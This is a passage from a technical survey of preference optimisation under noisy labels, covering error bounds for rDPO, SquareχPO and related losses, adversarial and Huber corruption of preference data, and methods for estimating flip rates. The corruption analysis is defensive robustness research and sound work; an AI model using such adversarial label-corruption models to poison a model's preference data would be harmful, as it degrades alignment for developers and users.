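This proof is simpler. Each of the αn overwritten labels changes the gradient by a vector of length at most 1/n, so together they change it by at most α. The curvature is at least γξ/2 in every direction, so the corruption moves the minimum by at most 2α/(γξ). An RLHF policy that always picks the answer with the highest fitted reward has a gap of the same order. Zhou and colleagues don't state the result for DPO, but for log-linear policies their argument from KL divergence to reward bounds the gap by B times the parameter error.

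For small α, a bound of order α is much better than one of order √α, but this one also divides by ξ, which can be tiny. If feature vectors have norm at most 1, ξ is at most 1/d. With 100 features, 1/(γξ) is at least 400, so α/(γξ) reaches 1 by the time 0.25% of the labels are corrupted, before accounting for the unknown constant C.

Discarding suspicious labels does not give a better rate. Zhou and colleagues compare their result with a 2022 method by Awasthi and colleagues, which alternates between fitting a logistic regression and discarding the labels that fit worst. That method's error is of order α log(1/α), whereas ordinary maximum likelihood achieves order α under uniform coverage.

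### Two earlier analyses of RLHF

Mandal and colleagues (2024) studied RLHF with an adversary who can alter both features and labels. According to Zhou and colleagues, that work treats an answer as a sequence of decisions. For a single decision, its bias is of order α^(1/4) when coverage is measured by a relative condition number, and close to √d · α/ξ under uniform coverage. At α = 0.01, α^(1/4) is 0.32 and √α is 0.1. Part of the difference arises because Mandal and colleagues address a harder problem, and Zhou and colleagues claim an advantage only for corrupted labels.

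According to Zhou and colleagues, the bound by Mandal and colleagues under uniform coverage has no factor of 1/γ because of the reversed inequality mentioned earlier. The proof needs a lower bound on the curvature of the logistic loss but uses ¼, its maximum value. The step as Zhou and colleagues quote it is therefore wrong, and correcting it restores the factor of 1/γ. The error affects how the bound depends on the range of rewards, but not its order in α.

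Bukharin and colleagues (2024) assume that labels are corrupted in a specific way and, according to Zhou and colleagues, bound the error of the reward model but not the performance of the policy trained on it.

### How SquareχPO changes DPO

The factor κ in the DPO bound covers every policy in the class. In *Square χPO*, Zhou and colleagues replace it with one that covers only the comparison policy, and they allow policies of any form, including neural networks. Their method changes the loss of χPO, a variant of DPO by Huang, Zhan and colleagues.

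χPO adds a χ² divergence to the KL penalty, so the objective becomes

E[r(x, a)] − β · [χ²(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

Let C_π be the average probability ratio used to measure coverage in the first section. The χ² divergence equals (C_π − 1)/2. For the policy that always answers c, C_π is 1,000, so the χ² term is about 500, while the KL term is 6.9.

That steep penalty is what permits single-policy coverage. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences on pairs from the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the resulting error in the estimated value of a policy π is at most √C_π · e. For the learned policy, this could be enormous. But for every value of C_π,

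√C_π · e ≤ βC_π/2 + e²/(2β),

and the penalty already subtracts βC_π/2, apart from a constant. A policy therefore cannot gain from answers whose rewards the data leave uncertain, and only the comparison policy's coverage remains in the bound. The KL term is too weak for this, because it grows only like the logarithm of the probability ratio.

Solving the new objective for the reward, as in DPO, gives

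r(x, a) = βφ(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + a term that is the same for every answer, with φ(u) = u + log u.

DPO uses log u where χPO uses φ(u), so changing DPO code to χPO means adding one term to each implicit reward. With β = 1, the earlier policy that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5 has a margin for c over b of 8.5 under DPO and 508 under χPO. The theory assumes that no policy in the class has a margin above some limit V. If V = 10, this assumption rules the policy out under χPO but not under DPO.

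SquareχPO then replaces the log loss with a squared loss on probabilities. With p = σ(z) as the predicted probability that the first answer wins, and a label y of 1 or 0, the loss is (p − y)², known as the Brier score in weather forecasting. Unlike IPO's squared loss on the margin, it is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability, so it recovers the true margin from clean labels. (The algorithm also clips the margin at twice the largest true reward, R, to keep extreme margins out of the bound.)

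A wrongly labelled pair with a margin of 7 has a log loss of 7.0 and a squared loss of just under 1. When pairs share parameters, minimising the log loss can worsen the fit on many correct pairs to accommodate one bad label. The squared loss limits this effect, with a gradient weight of 0.035 at a margin of −4, compared with 0.982 for DPO.

A bounded loss does not help when a single pair has many labels, because both losses fit the recorded share of wins. If a pair has a true win probability of 0.99 and 10% of its labels always favour the worse answer, the recorded share is 0.891. Both losses then fit a margin of 2.10, while the true margin is 4.60. The squared loss is also non-convex in the margin, so a policy that is confidently wrong learns slowly from correct labels, as it does under the noise-aware likelihood.

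The last change handles random flips at a known rate. Write the recorded label ỹ as +1 or −1 and the prediction on the same scale as 2p − 1. The loss becomes

[2p − 1 − ỹ/(1 − 2ε)]².

This rescaled label, which is ±1.25 at ε = 0.1, is the adjusted label from the rDPO analysis with labels coded as −1 and 1. Applying the general correction formula to the squared loss gives the same expression up to a constant. Unlike in corrected IPO, a smaller β cannot replace the rescaling, because 2p − 1 never exceeds 1.

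### The theorems for random flips and Huber corruption

Assume that clean labels follow Bradley-Terry with rewards between 0 and R, that the policy class Π contains the optimal policy for the penalised objective, and that training finds the exact minimiser. For a suitable β, the gap to any comparison policy π is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C_π · { √[log(|Π|/δ)/n] / (1 − 2ε) + √α }.

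|Π| is the number of policies in the class, and for infinite classes a covering number takes its place. The term √α is the cost of Huber corruption.

With random flips alone, α is zero and the gap shrinks like 1/√n for any policy class that meets the assumptions. This is a considerable advance on Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for neural policies, which kept an error that did not vanish. However, the factor e^(2R) grows quickly, from about 55 when R = 2 to about 3,000 when R = 4. The suitable β shrinks as the data grow and is hard to choose, because it depends on C_π and the fitting error, neither of which a developer knows in advance.

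Underneath is a result about least-squares regression. Zhou and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the fitted probabilities is at most of order

log(|Π|/δ)/[(1 − 2ε)²n] + α.

The analysis compares the squared loss of the fitted predictions with that of the true ones. Because predictions and labels are bounded, one bad label can change this comparison by at most a constant. A share α of bad labels therefore adds a term of order α to the mean squared error and one of order √α to the root mean squared error. This argument does not work for the log loss, which is unbounded.

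Zhou and colleagues suspect that α can be improved to α² for Huber corruption, and a short calculation supports this. Huber corruption shifts the average label on each pair by at most 2α on the ±1 scale, so its effect on the comparison is at most of order α times the root-mean-square error, instead of α times a constant. Solving for the root-mean-square error gives order α. At α = 0.01, that would reduce the corruption term in the gap from 0.1 to 0.01. The argument fails for a strong adversary, who can reverse every label on one topic.

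### Preferences that follow no reward model

Suppose answer a beats answer b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 0.9. No rewards can produce these preferences, because the reward of a would have to be both higher and lower than that of c. No single answer is best. A policy that always gives a loses 90% of its comparisons with one that always gives c, but a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any policy.

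Such a policy is called a minimax winner. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from being one. Preferences are scaled from −1 to 1, so winning 90% of the time scores 0.8. The gap is the strongest opponent's score against the policy minus the policy's own worst score against any opponent. It is zero for the equal mixture above and 1.6 for the policy that always answers a.

The iterative version of SquareχPO first fits a preference function to the labelled pairs, using the squared loss and rescaled labels. Wrong labels can affect the policy only through this function. The algorithm then improves the policy by self-play on m unlabelled prompts. In each round, an answer's reward is its estimated preference over an answer from the current policy, and penalties keep the new policy close to both the current policy and the reference policy.

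Let 𝓛 be the class of preference functions, which must contain the true one. The policy class must also contain the solution of every update, and V again limits the implicit rewards. For suitable settings, Zhou and colleagues bound the duality gap, up to constants, by the smallest value over C ≥ 1 of

s(C) + C · { V log(|Π|/δ)/√m + √[log(|𝓛||Π|/δ)/n] / (1 − 2ε) + √[α log(|Π|/δ)] }.

The quantity s(C) is how much better the strongest opponent overall does than the strongest one whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is at most C. A larger C reduces s(C) but multiplies the other errors. This dependence on coverage lies between single-policy and all-policy coverage. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences. Corruption also increases the error more here, since α now appears with the logarithm of the size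 of the policy class.

### Why flipping before corruption is worse

The earlier example with two kinds of noise showed that correcting for privacy flips magnifies any corruption that comes after them, because the learner also multiplies the corrupted labels by 1/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the corruption term in each bound when corruption comes before the flips and when it comes after, omitting factors that are the same for both orders.

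| Result | Corruption, then flips | Flips, then corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear DPO, pessimistic RLHF | √α | √α/(1 − 2ε) |
| RLHF with uniform coverage | α/ξ | α/[(1 − 2ε)ξ] |
| SquareχPO | √α | √[α/(1 − 2ε)] |

With a privacy parameter of 1, the extra factor is 2.16 in the first two rows and 1.47 for SquareχPO. With a parameter of 0.1, these factors rise to 20 and 4.5. The learner does not need to know the order, since the algorithm is the same in both cases. If corruption happens at both points, the errors add up.

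These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the order matters this much. In their unified analysis, Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is necessary under uniform coverage, as it is for estimating a mean. They also conjecture that its square root may suffice where the bias is of order √α.

They also tested the order with rDPO on GPT-2 large, using 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial decisions, 10% of them held out for testing. With α = 0.1, rDPO won these percentages of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model, given as means and standard deviations over five seeds:

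| Privacy parameter | Corruption, then flips | Flips, then corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6 ± 5.1 | 65.4 ± 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4 ± 2.8 | 58.6 ± 2.6 |

The direction of the result agrees with the theory, but the corruption step set a random 10% of the labels to the wrong answer. With a privacy parameter of 1, this makes about 31.5% of all labels wrong in one order and 34.2% in the other. With a parameter of 0.5, the figures are 40.2% and 44.0%. The experiment therefore compares two rates of random flips at each privacy setting and does not include an adversary.

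The order does not matter when a trusted party holds the raw labels and adds privacy only during training. Here, *Square χPO* gives a bound in which the errors due to privacy and corruption add. It samples a policy at random, giving lower probability to policies with higher squared loss. Boundedness again matters because it ensures that changing one example alters the total loss by at most 4.

### Uncorrected losses after a few training steps

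Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse uncorrected DPO, IPO and SLiC. Their theorem applies after a limited number of gradient steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They consider this closer to how developers fine-tune language models than assuming that training reaches a minimum. The theorem bounds the share of new pairs on which the margin has the wrong sign.

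Im and Li consider two kinds of data. In "mislabelled" data, random flips at a rate ε corrupt otherwise certain preferences. In "uncertain" data, the choice itself is random, and the better answer wins with probability σ(Δr/ω), where Δr is the difference in reward and a larger ω brings the labels closer to coin tosses. They obtain nearly the same results for both by converting ω into an equivalent flip rate.

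The analysis makes strong assumptions about the data. Each prompt has two possible one-token answers, and the prompts fall into two equally large groups with opposite preferred answers. The network's last-layer features for each group follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which resembles a normal distribution on the surface of a sphere. A parameter k, scaled by the number of features d, describes how tightly the features cluster around the group's mean direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, Im and Li found that the features had almost constant length and an average cosine similarity of 0.956 with their group mean. This supports the clustering assumption, but not the exact shape of the distribution.

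If the angle between the two groups is large enough and

ε ≤ ½ − O( [(2 + k)/k] · √(log N/N) )

for N training pairs, the share of wrongly ordered new pairs is, with high probability, at most

c · exp(−dk²/[5(2 + k)]).

With 512 features, the exponential is about 0.00004 at k = ½ and 0.47 at k = ⅛, so the guarantee depends heavily on how well the groups cluster. The flip rate ε does not appear in this bound and only determines how much data the theorem needs, with N growing at least like 1/[k²(1 − 2ε)²]. The expected error is ½ at ε = ½ and changes almost linearly with ε nearby.

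One theorem covers all three losses because every margin is zero at the start of training, so every pair has the same gradient weight. The first step moves the parameters along the sum of the feature vectors, each with the sign of its recorded label. Random flips at rate ε multiply the expected sum by 1 − 2ε but leave its direction unchanged. With enough pairs, the policy still learns the right order, but more slowly.

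A correction does not improve the ranking at this stage. At a margin of zero, rDPO's gradient weight is 0.5/(1 − 2ε), compared with 0.5 for DPO. This larger weight acts like a higher learning rate, and Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely cancels the rescaling. The two losses differ by more than scale only once the margins have grown. A correction can then restore the strength of preferences and prevent flipped labels from changing how a restricted policy class trades off pairs against each other. Im and Li leave the analysis of noise-robust losses to future work.

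They also expect the theorem to hold when flip rates differ between examples, with ε as the average rate, but that can't be true in general. Suppose both groups are tightly clustered with an angle of 70° between their means, and 40% of the labels flip in one group but none in the other. The average rate is 20%. The first step moves the parameters along the noisy group's mean multiplied by 0.2, minus the other group's mean. The noisy group's score is 0.2 − cos 70° = −0.14, so the policy gets every pair in that group wrong. With uniform flips at 20%, it would get both groups right.

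Im and Li first tested the theory with linear models on simulated features, averaging 100 runs per setting. Tighter groups or a larger training set kept accuracy high up to larger flip rates. They then fully fine-tuned Llama models on statements from Anthropic's persona datasets, with flip rates from 0 to 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between the two group means was 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions" and 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades". Accuracy on the better-separated behaviour stayed high up to larger flip rates under all three losses. The instruction-tuned version separated the groups most and was the most robust, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was worst on both measures.

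### Which results reach neural language models

| Result | Policies covered | What training must do | Error bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO with a strong adversary | Log-linear, fixed features | Minimise a convex loss | Sub-optimality gap |
| SquareχPO with random flips or Huber corruption | Any class that contains the optimal policy | Minimise a non-convex loss exactly | Sub-optimality gap |
| SquareχPO for general preferences | Any class that contains the solution of every update | Solve each fitting problem exactly | Duality gap |
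| DPO, IPO and SLiC with random flips | Networks whose features meet the clustering assumption | Take a limited number of gradient steps | Share of pairs in the wrong order |

The adversarial bound for rDPO, like the random-flip bound, applies to a language model only if training changes just the last layer. Ordinary optimisation can then find the minimum the bound requires.

SquareχPO's theorems cover neural networks, but the size of the policy class makes the bound useless at realistic scales. A network with one billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(16 billion) policies, so log|Π| can reach about 11 billion. In that case, √(log|Π|/n) drops below 1 only with more than 11 billion preference pairs, and the bound multiplies this term by e^(2R). No known method is guaranteed to find the exact minimum of the squared loss for such a network, either.

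Im and Li study the setting closest to how developers train, and their experiments include full fine-tuning. But their theorem concerns the choice between two tokens when labels are flipped at random, and a policy can order such pairs correctly while still generating poor answers. None of these results gives a useful numerical bound on the gap in true reward for a fully trained language model that writes long answers, even when the labels are clean.

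## Setting the flip rate when it is unknown or varies

The corrected loss needs a value for the flip rate ε. With randomised response the software sets it, but with ordinary annotators a developer has to guess or estimate it. A bad guess can do more harm than using the uncorrected loss.

### What a wrong rate costs

Suppose a developer trains with rDPO at a rate ε′ while the true rate is ε. With many labels on a pair, the fitted win probability is (p̃ − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′), where p̃ is the recorded share of wins. These are the fitted margins when ε is 0.1:

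| Rate used, ε′ | True p = 0.6 | True p = 0.9 | True p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 2.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 2.68 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 3.11 | infinite |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | infinite | infinite |

At p = 0.9 and ε′ = 0.2, the formula gives a probability of 1.03. No margin can produce a probability above 1, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

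Setting the assumed flip rate ε′ below the true rate ε is a mild error, equivalent to running plain DPO on labels with a flip rate of (ε − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′). For ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.05, that rate is 0.056. An overestimate exaggerates every preference, and a pair's margin diverges once ε′ reaches the share of recorded votes for the less popular answer. On near-certain pairs that share is barely above ε, so even a slight overestimate can make the margin diverge. A developer who thinks the rate is between 0.05 and 0.15 should therefore pick a value near the bottom of the range.

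Liang and colleagues object that rDPO tolerates noise only if ε′ equals the true rate exactly. This is true of the minimiser, but the table shows that setting ε′ somewhat too low still removes part of the shrinkage.

When flip rates vary, using the average rate overcorrects some pairs and undercorrects others. The annotators described earlier err on 5% of easy pairs and 35% of close ones, so the average rate is 0.2 if the two kinds are equally common. Correcting every pair at 0.2 gives an easy pair with p = 0.99 an infinite margin, and a close pair with p = 0.6 a margin of 0.20 instead of 0.41.

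The noise-aware likelihood has the same fitted margins as rDPO but is less sensitive during training to an overestimated flip rate. With p̃ = 0.82 and ε′ = 0.2, when the margin has reached 5, rDPO still pushes it up by an average of 0.04 per label, compared with 0.0006 for the likelihood.

### Which data reveal the rate

Votes on pairs with similar rewards provide almost no information about the flip rate ε. For a small reward difference z, σ(z) is about ½ + z/4, so the recorded win probability is about ½ + (1 − 2ε)z/4. A reward difference of (1 − 2ε)z with no flips would give nearly the same probability. For example, a reward difference of 0.5 with 20% flips gives a recorded probability of 0.5735, and a difference of 0.3 with no flips gives 0.5744. Telling these apart would take about a million votes.

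Near-certain pairs are much more informative about the flip rate because almost every vote for the worse answer is a flip. Even if p is known exactly, one vote on a pair with p = 0.99 is as informative as about 60 votes on pairs with p = 0.6 when the flip rate is 0.1. A developer can plant near-certain pairs by matching a correct answer with gibberish, then count the votes for gibberish. Annotators probably slip less often on these than on hard pairs, so the estimate will probably be too low, which is the safer direction.

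A trusted subset also works, provided that it separates flips from the randomness of choice. Suppose careful judges relabel some pairs with p = 0.9 whose recorded labels have a flip rate of 0.1. They will contradict 24.4% of the recorded labels, far more than 10%, because careful judges also disagree with each other on 18% of such pairs. If D is the share of recorded labels that a careful judge contradicts, and D₀ is the share of pairs on which two careful judges disagree, then

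ε = (D − D₀)/(1 − 2D₀),

which gives 0.064/0.64 = 0.1. The formula needs two careful labels per pair, but p may differ from pair to pair as long as ε does not. With 500 such pairs the standard error is about 0.03, so a cautious developer might use 0.07 rather than 0.1.

Repeated labels on ordinary pairs give an upper limit on ε. Under random flips, p̃ always lies between ε and 1 − ε, so if 97% of the votes on some large group of pairs go to the same answers, ε is at most 0.03.

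When several annotators label the same pairs, one can also estimate how reliable each annotator is. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard method in 1979, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to preference data. It alternates between inferring the true preference on each pair and estimating each annotator's reliability, then gives more weight to pairs with consistent, reliable labels. Such models assume one true preference per pair, so a careful vote for the less popular answer counts as an error. On pairs with p = 0.9 and no flips, they would estimate an error rate of 0.1. Using that figure as ε′ in rDPO would make the margins grow to infinity.

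### What a noisy validation set can show

Developers usually choose settings by their score on held-out data, but here the held-out labels contain flips too. The next table shows how the policies fitted at each ε′ score on noisy validation labels, again for the pair with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

| Rate used, ε′ | Accuracy | Plain DPO loss | rDPO loss at the same ε′ | Noise-aware likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
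| 0 | 82% | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 0.05 | 82% | 0.476 | 0.413 | 0.471 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.501 | 0.325 | 0.471 |
| 0.15 | 82% | 0.603 | 0.177 | 0.471 |
| 0.2 | 82% | infinite | minus infinity | 0.473 |

The plain DPO loss is always lowest with no correction, because an uncorrected policy predicts the noisy labels best. The rDPO loss is always lowest at the largest ε′, so comparing it across rates is meaningless. The likelihood loss rules out ε′ = 0.2 but cannot distinguish between the smaller values. It can do so when many pairs share parameters, but only by relying on the assumed link function.

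Accuracy on noisy held-out labels is still useful for choosing other hyperparameters. Random flips at rate ε change a policy's expected accuracy from A on clean labels to ε + (1 − 2ε)A, which shrinks the differences between policies but preserves their order. Held-out accuracy also gives an approximate upper bound on the flip rate, because no policy's expected accuracy on the noisy labels can exceed 1 − ε.

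Clean validation labels or a trusted judge of the generated answers allow a fair choice of ε′, but the best-scoring value is still not an estimate of ε. Raising ε′ enlarges the margins, much as lowering β strengthens the policy's preferences, so a search over ε′ with β fixed may only compensate for a poorly chosen β. Liang and colleagues kept β fixed for their rDPO baseline while searching over rates from 0.1 to 0.4 separately for each dataset and noise level.

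### How often real labels disagree

Many papers state that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong. *PORT* (2026) takes this figure from Liang and colleagues, who cite seven earlier works for it, so neither paper measured it.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, sort 10,461 comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair, by how far the annotators agreed. The annotators were unanimous on 42% and divided on 46%, and on the other 12% most of them called a tie. They also report that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback.

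Neither result is a flip rate, because both include close calls and the reward model also makes mistakes. But a judge that has never seen the recorded labels cannot predict random flips, so it must disagree with at least a share ε of the labels. The UltraFeedback figure therefore implies that ε is at most about 0.23 on that dataset, if the flips are random and the reward model was not trained on these labels. Errors that the dataset's labeller and the reward model share, such as a bias towards long answers, would not show up as disagreements.

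### One rate per annotator

The method in *RE-PO*, robust enhanced policy optimization, estimates flip rates during training. Each annotator k has a reliability η_k, the probability that a label from k is correct, so the annotator's flip rate is 1 − η_k. The method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing hidden facts (here, which labels are correct) and refitting the model to those guesses:

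- For each label, compute the probability w that it is correct, w = pη/[pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)], where p is the policy's probability for the recorded winner.
- Update the policy with the loss w·l(z) + (1 − w)·l(−z), treating w as fixed.
- Move η_k towards the average w of annotator k's labels in the current batch.

On the example pair with η = 0.9, a label for a gets w = 0.988 and a label for b gets 0.5, which matches the earlier count of wrong votes on that pair. For DPO, working out the gradient shows that the policy update is a step on the noise-aware likelihood with ε = 1 − η, so the new part is the learned rate rather than the loss.

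For other losses, *RE-PO* defines the policy's preference probability as σ(l(−z) − l(z)). With IPO's squared loss, l(−z) − l(z) is proportional to z, so the resulting "robust IPO" is a logistic loss with a different scale, closer to DPO than to IPO. *RE-PO* acknowledges that the method can change the objective of such losses.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy whose probabilities already equal the true ones, so it gives no finite-sample guarantee and doesn't account for the policy's own errors. Under these assumptions, repeated updates of η_k converge to the true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1, unless the probabilities all equal one half. The speed of convergence again depends on near-certain pairs. Close to the solution at η = 0.9, each update removes about 90% of the remaining error if every pair has p = 0.99, but only 1.5% if every pair has p = 0.6.

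The result fails if the policy is overconfident. If every pair has p = 0.9 and no labels flip, but the policy predicts 0.99, the estimated flip rate settles at about 0.09. Reversing every preference and replacing η with 1 − η also leaves the likelihood unchanged, so there is a second, mirror-image solution. Starting from a competent model and a high η steers training away from that solution, but *RE-PO* warns that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method fail.

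The main experiments added no flips and treated all labels as the work of one annotator. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, these were the win rates adjusted for answer length:

| Training loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with *RE-PO* | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The seven-point gain on Mistral depends on starting with η = 0.9. Starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. If the estimates converged as in the theorem, the starting value would hardly matter. On MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each of 227 annotators, the method raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama.

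The most direct test of the estimates used a small Qwen model and copies of UltraFeedback in which a controlled share of the labels were flipped. GPT-4o's labels served as the ground truth. The estimated reliabilities were close to the true ones, both for one annotator and for two annotators of different quality.

### A flip rate predicted from the pair

An annotator's average flip rate does not capture errors that depend on the pair. Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method of Xu and colleagues, predicts a rate for each pair with logistic regression, ε(x) = σ(⟨ω, h⟩ + ω₀). The features h describe the lengths of the two answers, their log-probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. Each feature is an average or an absolute difference, so swapping the answers does not change the predicted rate. FA-DPO trains the policy on the noise-aware likelihood with these rates. After a warm-up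 for the flip model, FA-DPO alternates between the two models, training each for a few batches at a time.

Rewards and flip rates are harder to identify separately when the flip rate depends on the size of the margin. Large rewards with many flips on close pairs can produce nearly the same votes as smaller rewards with fewer flips, and the two cases can be distinguished only by relying on the assumed formulas.

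Xu and colleagues prove two results. The first is that, with the true flip rates and unlimited data, the loss has the same minimiser as the clean loss. As with any noise-aware likelihood, this requires a policy class that contains the true preferences. The second is that gradient descent on ω converges at a steady rate if the policy already predicts the true preferences. Neither is a finite-sample result, and neither shows how an error in the estimated flip rates affects the policy.

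The convergence result also looks too strong. Xu and colleagues describe fitting ω as convex logistic regression, but that holds only if every preference is certain. At p = 0.9, the loss on a label stays between −log 0.9 and −log 0.1 however far ω moves, and a bounded function that isn't constant can't be convex. But the average loss curves upwards near the correct ω, so a local version of the result is plausible.

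In the experiments, a logistic model scored every pair on features like those above, and a pair's label was flipped if its score exceeded 0.8. The learner's flip model used only the lengths. The results below are for 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs ranked correctly, and the win rate is against the starting model.

| Model and data | Accuracy: DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
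|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 67.3% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 45.0% | 59.0% |

FA-DPO's accuracy gains are very large, but this noise suits it unusually well. The noise flips every pair in a recognisable group and no others, so a method that finds the group can reverse its labels, which a uniform correction cannot do. If the noise were human errors on 35% of close pairs, FA-DPO could recover much less. The win rates are also erratic. For Pythia on UltraFeedback, plain DPO's win rate rose from 56.4% with 20% of the labels flipped to 64.4% with 40%.

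On HH Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was at least 96.8% with the warm-up and between 77% and 85% without it.

### Clean, flipped or tied

Some pairs have no better answer, so neither keeping nor reversing the label is right. Posterior label correction (PLC-DPO), by Cho and colleagues, therefore treats a label as possibly clean, flipped or a tie. It measures how many standard deviations each pair's margin z lies above or below a running average. A large positive value gives more weight to a clean label, a large negative value to a flipped one, and a value near zero to a tie. The loss mixes −log σ(z) for a clean label, −log σ(−z) for a flipped one and log(1 + e^|z|) for a tie. The tie term pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins as plain DPO and phases in the mixture, mainly on pairs where one of the three possibilities clearly dominates.

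These weights do not estimate the flip rate, because the method compares each margin with the average, so some pairs look suspicious even in perfect data. With 5% of the labels flipped on purpose, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.265, and with 30% it was 0.470. Cho and colleagues call the weights routing signals rather than calibrated probabilities. They prove no theorem about the method and leave its theory to future work.

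The weights do help identify reversed labels. When 20% of labels were reversed, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.473 for those labels and 0.197 for the others. A randomly chosen reversed label had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unreversed one 73% of the time. On MultiPref, the weight on "tied" rose only slightly, from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called ties.

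With Qwen2.5-7B on the Nectar dataset, PLC-DPO won 50.0% of comparisons against plain DPO when no flips were added, and 72.3% with 30% flips. On the same noisy data, ROPO won 69.3% and *RE-PO* won 55.1%. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with exact ties, PLC-DPO won 68.5% against DPO and *RE-PO* won 51.6%. A reward model judged most of these comparisons, usually after one training run. On the 80-prompt Vicuna benchmark, the standard deviation over three seeds was seven points.

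Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO, while *RE-PO* averaged 49.2%, slightly worse than no correction. *RE-PO*'s own experiments showed gains. Different judges and settings may explain the conflict, since *RE-PO* depends heavily on its starting reliability. The runner-up, at 55.5%, is labelled rDPO, but Cho and colleagues cite a paper on answer length for it, so it may not be the corrected loss.

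### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

ROPO does not estimate the flip rate. Besides using the mixed loss described earlier, it alternates training with a filtering step that discards a preset share ρ of the pairs, those with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues recommend ρ = 0.2 after trying 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but concede that a preset share may remove too many pairs or too few.

For each discarded prompt, the model writes three new answers. ROPO pairs each new answer with each of the two original answers, always labels the original as the winner, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. This reuses the prompt but assumes that the model's own answer is worse. In one ablation with Mistral-7B, the step raised the win rate from 89.4% to 91.1% without added flips but lowered it from 88.1% to 87.7% with 40% flips.

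Their theorems show that the best weights are all 0 or 1 and that the alternation never raises the objective, so the objective converges. Two other results give conditions for telling flipped labels from clean ones before training ends. With 30% flips and preferences of 60%, the DPO policy's probabilities must be within 0.04 of their final values to guarantee that a flipped label has a higher loss than a clean one. With the sigmoid loss, within 0.5 is enough. These results concern losses or given weights, not the error from n samples. They don't use an estimated flip rate, so error in such an estimate can't affect them.

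Both losses fall as the margin rises, so for the same policy they discard the same pairs. ROPO's advantage over DPO in filtering therefore comes from the policy that its loss trains. In an experiment on forum summaries with Llama-2-7B, among the fifth of pairs with the highest loss, 60% had flipped labels under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. The other 40% of the labels discarded under ROPO had not been flipped.

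Filtering also discards honest minority votes. In the example pair, removing the 18 votes for b makes the vote for a unanimous and the margin infinite. Filters, like the symmetric losses, need no flip rate. Both can help recover the better answer but not the strength of the preference.

### Counting the error in the rate

None of these four methods comes with a finite-sample guarantee for the trained policy. For random flips, though, the proof of the rDPO bound can absorb an error in the rate. At the true margin, using ε̂ instead of ε shifts the average push on a pair by

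(ε − ε̂)(1 − 2p)/(1 − 2ε̂),

which is never larger than |ε̂ − ε|/(1 − 2ε̂). Carrying this through the same gradient and curvature steps adds a term of order |ε̂ − ε|/[γβ(1 − 2ε̂)] to the parameter error of a log-linear policy. The limits on the parameters keep the margins finite if ε̂ is too high.

More preference pairs do not reduce the added term unless they improve ε̂. If ε̂ is estimated from m carefully relabelled pairs, its error shrinks like 1/√m, so the total error is of order √(d/n) + 1/√m, apart from the factors above. The calculation extends to rates that vary between pairs, with the largest error in any pair's rate replacing |ε̂ − ε|, if the estimates come from a separate dataset and stay well below one half. It would cover an rDPO loss with a different rate for each pair, but not FA-DPO, whose likelihood is not convex and which uses the same labels to estimate the rates and train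 the policy.

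## Testing a correction with injected noise

Real datasets do not record which of their labels are wrong, so researchers usually test a correction by adding errors themselves. They take labels they treat as clean, flip a known share, train on the result and evaluate on data without added flips. They also train plain DPO on both the original and the flipped labels, and the difference in performance shows how much damage the flips did and how much a correction could recover.

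The original labels usually contain errors before any noise is injected. If 10% of them are already flipped at random and the experimenter flips 20%, the total error rate is 0.1 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.26, because a label flipped twice is correct again. Setting ε to 0.2 then corrects too little, which is safer than correcting too much.

### The first tests of rDPO

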